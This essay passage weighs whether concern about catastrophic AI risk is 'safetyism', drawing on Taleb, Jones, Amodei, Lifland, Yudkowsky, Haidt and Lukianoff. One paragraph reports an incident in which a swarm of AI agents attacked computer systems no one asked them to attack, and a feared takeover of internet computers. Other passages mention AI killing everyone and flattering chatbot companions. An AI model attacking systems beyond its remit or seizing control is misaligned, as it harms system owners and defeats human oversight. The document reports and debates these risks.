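A defender of applying "safetyism" to catastrophic AI risk can argue that societies learn to handle a technology by using it, having accidents and fixing what went wrong. A country that tolerates no accidents with today's AI may be less able to cope with future AI, much as a sheltered child becomes a less capable adult. Delay also means that some people die whom faster progress would have saved. Amodei, who wants to slow down, gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

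This argument keeps much of the book's reasoning but applies it to a society instead of a child. However, exposure strengthens only those who survive it. A student who hears a hateful speech can go to another lecture the next day, but a species cannot learn from a disaster that makes it extinct.

Taleb, from whom Lukianoff and Haidt borrowed antifragility, drew the same distinction four years before their book came out. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues separate harm that stays local from "ruin", which is irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. Where ruin is possible, they want the people proposing an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept progress by tinkering because local failure, unlike global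 failure, "serves as information for improvement."

They support this with two mathematical arguments. The first is that small risks accumulate with repetition. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, taking it once may seem reasonable, but the chance of surviving *n* repetitions is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% after 10,000 repetitions and less than 1% after 50,000. The second is that extinction lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

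Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. They do not apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would stay local. Here they partly agree with Andreessen, who also thought strict precaution was wrong for nuclear power.

AI looks more like the crops, at least if it can spread by itself. In September 2026 Amodei described an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

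Taken literally, the rule is close to what Lukianoff and Haidt condemned because it ignores how unlikely a danger is, although the danger it addresses, ruin, is never trivial. The book refers to *reasonable* trade-offs, so whether the rule counts as safetyism depends on whether it is ever reasonable to risk extinction.

Critics who think AI safety has become safetyism can reply that nobody has shown that AI could cause ruin. Andreessen made this point when he asked for a testable hypothesis. Taleb and colleagues would answer that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. But they do require some reason to think the harm could spread everywhere. They mock the idea of applying their rule to the Loch Ness monster, whose damage would be confined to the lake. Critics can therefore fairly ask how AI would cause extinction, though demanding proof is asking too much. The OpenAI incident is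 part of an answer because it shows agents attacking on their own initiative, but hijacking computers is still far from causing human extinction.

A better reply is that doing without AI may also carry some chance of infinite loss, because AI might prevent extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic. The rule then gives no answer. Taleb and colleagues reject a similar defence of modified crops, comparing their use against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison works because famine, however terrible, is not ruin, but it works less well when the alternative could also kill everyone. They also argue that adding a technology to prevent one danger tends to create new ones, which is a sensible warning but not a proof.

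Their rule also depends on someone judging correctly which technologies could cause ruin. The August 2014 critique *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* called the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and "biologically naive". People applying the rule to AI could get the computer science wrong in the same way.

### Putting a price on extinction

Other people do weigh the risk of extinction against AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out when the gains from AI would justify that risk. He supposes that each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

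He starts by valuing a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year therefore carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should run it. As they get richer, though, extra consumption means less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more in comparison. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

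How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Jones first assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility). The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is then 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when log *c* = 4, or when consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three.

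Jones then assumes that the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In the version economists label γ = 2, the value of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. People should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12%, more than the 10% gain, so people should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so nobody should use them to set a date for stopping. But they show that wanting to stop AI is not in itself a sign of safetyism. Two people with the same values, both willing to make trade-offs, could disagree about whether to run it for forty years or not at all because one puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 2%.

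Jones also gives some support to Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would cause deaths. In another version of the model, society takes a single gamble at the start. With γ = 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their appeal the way extra consumption does.

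These limits may be too high. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer, which is the main benefit advocates of a slowdown hope for.

### From limited delays to a ban

Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) depends on that possibility. He says that developers can change the risk by how they build AI, and rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He accepts that the risk will never be zero. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI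 safely was impossible.

Amodei does support limited delays. He proposes that a much stronger model should not help build later models for roughly the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also thought a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In his September essay, he asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers.

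This reasoning weighs trade-offs throughout, and calling it safetyism would make the word meaningless. Amodei is a fairly easy test, though, because he has strong reasons to keep building AI. He runs a company that, according to Lotz, had gone public less than two weeks before the November essay.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is a harder case. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small will take many years. His group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

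Even so, Lifland's support for a pause is conditional. He wants to use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead, he would want the United States to resume development, but as slowly as it can without losing to China. That is a trade-off, though perhaps mostly between two dangers, since he may also fear a Chinese victory for safety reasons.

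Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 article in Time, calling for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs and saying governments should be willing to destroy a data centre used to break the ban. He argued that nobody knew how to make a superhuman AI care about people, so building one under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated the ban.

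Yudkowsky had therefore weighed the medical benefits and decided they were not worth much extra risk. Most people who are willing to make trade-offs would decide the same at the odds he gave. The case against him is that his odds are wrong, and critics would have to show that by arguing about how AI works rather than about his attitude to safety.

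## What Haidt and Lukianoff have said about AI

Haidt does not seem to have called AI safety "safetyism" or commented on the people who do. He wants much stricter limits on AI for children. Lukianoff told Congress in 2024 that officials might, in the name of safety, restrict what AI can say. Andreessen had made a similar argument, but Lukianoff did not use the word "safetyism" in that testimony.

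### Overprotected offline, underprotected online

Haidt came to AI through his work on phones. The author Cal Newport recounts in *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?* that after the 2018 book, Haidt began to wonder whether he had underrated smartphones and social media as a cause of teenagers' worsening mental health. In 2019 he started collecting the research with Twenge and Zach Rausch, and in 2024 he published *The Anxious Generation*, which sold more than a million copies in its first year.

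In the book, Haidt claims that adults overprotect children in the physical world and underprotect them online. The claim about overprotection continues the argument against safetyism. He argues that from the 1990s, parents in the United States, Britain and Canada increasingly stopped letting children play unsupervised and take small risks. Then, in the early 2010s, teenagers swapped flip phones for smartphones and moved their social lives onto social media. They spent much less time together in person, so they had even fewer chances to learn how to get along with people.

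Haidt wants both more risk and more protection for the same child. His test, roughly, is whether an experience gives the child practice at something. In *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, his TED talk of April 2026, he described a mother in Utah who let her seven-year-old son go into a restaurant alone to buy their lunch. The boy came out and said his legs were still shivering but he wanted to do it again. The errand was much like the elevator treatment in the 2015 essay, and an evening of short videos offers no comparable practice.

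### The 2023 essay with Eric Schmidt

On 5 May 2023, less than three weeks after *Against Safetyism* appeared, Haidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* in The Atlantic. Near the start they write that in February "we learned that AI might soon want to kill us all", and mention the New York Times reporter's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot. The line sounds half-joking, and the essay is about other dangers.

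Haidt summarised the essay for his newsletter, After Babel, in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*. He and Schmidt expected AI to flood public conversation with garbage, to help companies, criminals and foreign agents manipulate people, to make social media more addictive for children, and to strengthen authoritarian governments at the expense of democracies. They proposed five reforms:

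- Platforms authenticate all users, including bots.
- AI-generated images, video and sound carry a label.
- Platforms share data with users, officials and researchers.
- The law makes platforms liable for some of the choices they make and the content they promote.
- The age of "internet adulthood" rises to 16, with enforcement.

Haidt wrote that he and Schmidt were generally wary of heavy-handed regulation where markets could solve a problem. But they thought these problems needed some government action, because a company or family that holds back alone may only put itself at a disadvantage. They also accepted that AI could bring global prosperity, so they were weighing trade-offs.

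In this same newsletter post, Haidt defines "safetyism" as "the worship of safety" and blames it for the loss of children's free play. He discusses AI in the next paragraph without using the word. He may not have seen a connection, or may not have known that other writers had just made one.

### Chatbots as children's friends

By 2025 Haidt was urging adults to stop children from befriending chatbots. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said that better content moderation would not solve the problem. He said that children have to learn to deal with "real people who are frustrating", and that a companion that flatters them and takes orders will not teach them how. He made a similar argument about schoolwork in an interview with the World Economic Forum, saying that children need to do hard things thousands of times and that AI offers them a shortcut.

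These objections follow from the 2018 book's claim that children need some stress to grow. On this view, a chatbot that always agrees with them is a kind of overprotection. A parent could therefore reject safetyism and chatbot friends for the same reason.

In November 2025 Haidt co-wrote *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* for After Babel. The article also tells parents not to buy AI toys, and recommends assuming that new technologies that "radically alter childhood are harmful until demonstrated to be safe". This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which Andreessen had called deeply immoral, though Haidt applies it only to childhood. He and his co-writers argue that scientists can take decades to agree about such harms, and that the delay over social media has already harmed many young people.

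Haidt and his fellow writers compare chatbots to intelligent aliens who land on Earth and seem friendly. Parents would surely keep their children away from the aliens until they knew much more. The writers urge caution partly because nobody can really explain why chatbots behave as they do. People who fear an AI catastrophe often make the same point, but Haidt and his fellow writers use it only to argue for protecting children.

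They admit that research on AI companions is sparse. The major study they cite, from 2025, linked using chatbots for companionship with lower wellbeing, especially among people with few friends offline, heavy users and people who confided a lot in the chatbot. The chatbots may have made these people unhappy, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy. Several short studies found benefits such as reduced loneliness, but they usually compared chatbots with watching YouTube or being alone, never with human company. Haidt and his fellow writers base their case mostly on the presumption of harm, and this evidence doesn't justify their claim that "we can be confident" chatbots will replace children's human relationships rather than add to them.

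They also quote a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, an Associated Press article, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report Pew Research Center figures that are hard to reconcile with this. Only 64% of teenagers told Pew they had used an AI chatbot, and about 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice. The first survey probably defined companions very broadly, so the share of teenagers with anything like a chatbot friend is likely far below 72%.

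In his TED talk, Haidt said that minors should have no AI product that conveys that it understands or cares about them. He would require years of testing before companies offer AI therapists to children, and he warned schools not to adopt AI without good evidence that it helps, as they had done with laptops. He also wants companies to be liable for the damage they do. He complained to the World Economic Forum that social media companies had never faced a jury. Juries in New Mexico and California then found against Meta in March 2026.

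OpenAI has since moved some way towards Haidt's position. Huamani and Ortutay report that in August 2026 it introduced teen accounts that rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. But Haidt and Rausch had written, in an introduction to another essay on After Babel, that nobody could trust the companies to make social chatbots safe for children. In October 2026, Haidt told the Associated Press that AI was "a much bigger threat to children even than social media".

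Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the same reporters that AI is harder to restrict than social media because its benefits to teenagers, such as tutoring, are easier to see. Haidt says children don't need a head start with AI because the tools are easy enough to learn later. His argument addresses parents' worries about careers, but not the benefit of AI tutoring to a child who needs it now.

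### Whether the phone campaign is itself safetyism

The tension Lemieux noticed in the 2018 book also appears in Haidt's campaign against phones and chatbots. Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media (Ep. 209)*, an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, suggests that "good old human resilience" may let children adapt more easily than Haidt thinks. This comes close to accusing Haidt of treating children as fragile.

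Other critics call the campaign a moral panic. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, endorses the psychologist Candice Odgers's view that banning children from social media would harm their mental health more than social media does. Odgers points out that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows. These gains are weak evidence against Haidt, because his claims concern anxiety, loneliness and attention, and because a teenager alone in a bedroom with a phone has fewer chances to drink or fight. Odgers's warning about bans is a more serious objection, because some isolated teenagers have most of their friends online.

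*In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a debate at Columbia University where Ava Smithing argued that social media companies should rethink their business models entirely instead of just locking children out. Her position is compatible with all of Haidt's claims about harm.

Haidt's best reply to the charge of safetyism is that he wants children to have less protection offline, which someone who treated safety as sacred would be unlikely to want. MIT News' *Personal tech, social media, and the “decline of humanity”* (2026) lists the four reforms his advocacy group supports: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and more independence, free play and responsibility for children.

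He also cites dozens of experiments in which people who greatly reduced their social media use for at least a week became less anxious and depressed. The participants were mostly young adults, so the results are weaker evidence about thirteen-year-olds, and a short break is different from years without an account. In their introduction to an essay by Casey Mock, the policy director of Haidt's movement, After Babel's editors replied to critics who want firmer evidence before governments act. They wrote that definitive proof of cause and effect is the wrong standard for making policy.

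That is reasonable, since legislators rarely have such proof. But Haidt's rule for new technologies puts the burden of proof on companies, and he doesn't say what would meet it. If a company had to show that its chatbot would never harm any child, no chatbot would pass, and the rule would come close to safetyism. If it only had to show in trials that the benefits outweighed the harms, the rule would be an ordinary trade-off, like those drug regulators make.

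### Haidt on adults and catastrophe

Haidt told the World Economic Forum that he doesn't want to pass laws telling adults what to do, although one of the reforms he proposed with Schmidt, authentication, would apply to everyone. He is still very pessimistic about what AI will do to adults. He thinks happiness depends on people's relationships with their work, with one another and with something larger than themselves, and he expects AI to damage all three. He says that AI will soon do almost everything better than humans, so people will struggle to find meaningful work, and that a universal basic income would guarantee "mass meaninglessness".

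In his MIT lecture in March 2026, Haidt said that AI would accelerate "the decline of humanity". He meant that people are becoming less intelligent, less happy and less competent, though he thought they could still reverse the decline. He recommended "a generally negative view" of both social media and AI, but also said that he loves technology and his iPhone.

Haidt does not seem to have said whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction, or whether companies should pause or slow its development. His opinion of chatbots for children doesn't settle either question, since someone who wants to ban AI toys may or may not fear extinction.

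### Lukianoff's testimony

Lukianoff discussed AI regulation in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, his written testimony to the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. He argues that people get closer to the truth through slow, decentralised testing of ideas, including ideas that seem wrong or useless. The printing press, the telegraph and the internet made this easier by spreading information, and he thinks AI could do even more.

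He therefore feared a "regulatory panic" that would let a few Americans decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment" (he put both words in quotation marks), which ideas and questions everyone else may explore. Like Andreessen, he treats alignment as a possible cover for controlling speech.

Lukianoff also says that universities' attempts to regulate hate speech led them to punish people just for reading about racism, and that AI programs similarly refuse to answer questions about prohibited topics. The 2015 essay described one such case, that of the Indianapolis student with the book about the Klan. But his complaint about AI is that it restricts inquiry. He doesn't claim that cautious chatbots make their users fragile.

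His other main worry is concentrated power. He thinks heavy regulation would probably leave a few existing companies in control of AI, with the government's backing. He also thinks experts' ideological biases often end up in AI models, so people need competing models to check against one another. He adds that restricting American programmers could give the lead to foreign adversaries.

These are good arguments against rules about what a chatbot may say. They apply less well to a rule requiring companies to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because such a rule would not impose an official opinion on anyone. It could still favour big companies, since small ones would find the tests harder to afford. In his testimony, Lukianoff doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of rule or name an AI bill that he would support or oppose.

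He comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he says that decentralised AI gives people a better chance of defeating "our staunchest rivals or even Skynet or Big Brother". Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He may have meant it as a joke. If he was serious, the argument is that many independent AI systems could stop a rogue one. That argument depends on defence being easier than attack. If one careless developer could release an AI that nobody else could stop, having more developers would increase the danger.

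Lukianoff also calls AI's potential "frightening", but he doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or say what he would do about one. He opposes controls on speech, but he might still accept limits on training the most powerful models. He testified more than two years before Amodei called for a slowdown, so his testimony is a poor guide to what Lukianoff thinks of that proposal.

Haidt appears to disagree with FIRE, Lukianoff's organisation, about age checks. Lukianoff told the subcommittee that FIRE was challenging a Utah law that required all social media users to verify their age. Nine months earlier, Haidt and Schmidt had proposed that platforms authenticate every user and enforce a minimum age of 16. Platforms can hardly enforce an age limit without checking ages, but checking everyone makes it harder for adults to read and speak anonymously.

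Lukianoff and Haidt have also used the same image to make opposite points. Lukianoff said the history of the printing press shows that "attempts to put the genie back in the bottle will fail". In his TED talk two years later, Haidt said "we are putting the genie back in the bottle", and that more than a dozen countries had committed to following Australia's age limit for social media. Lukianoff was talking about AI in general and Haidt about phones and social media in childhood, so both could be right.
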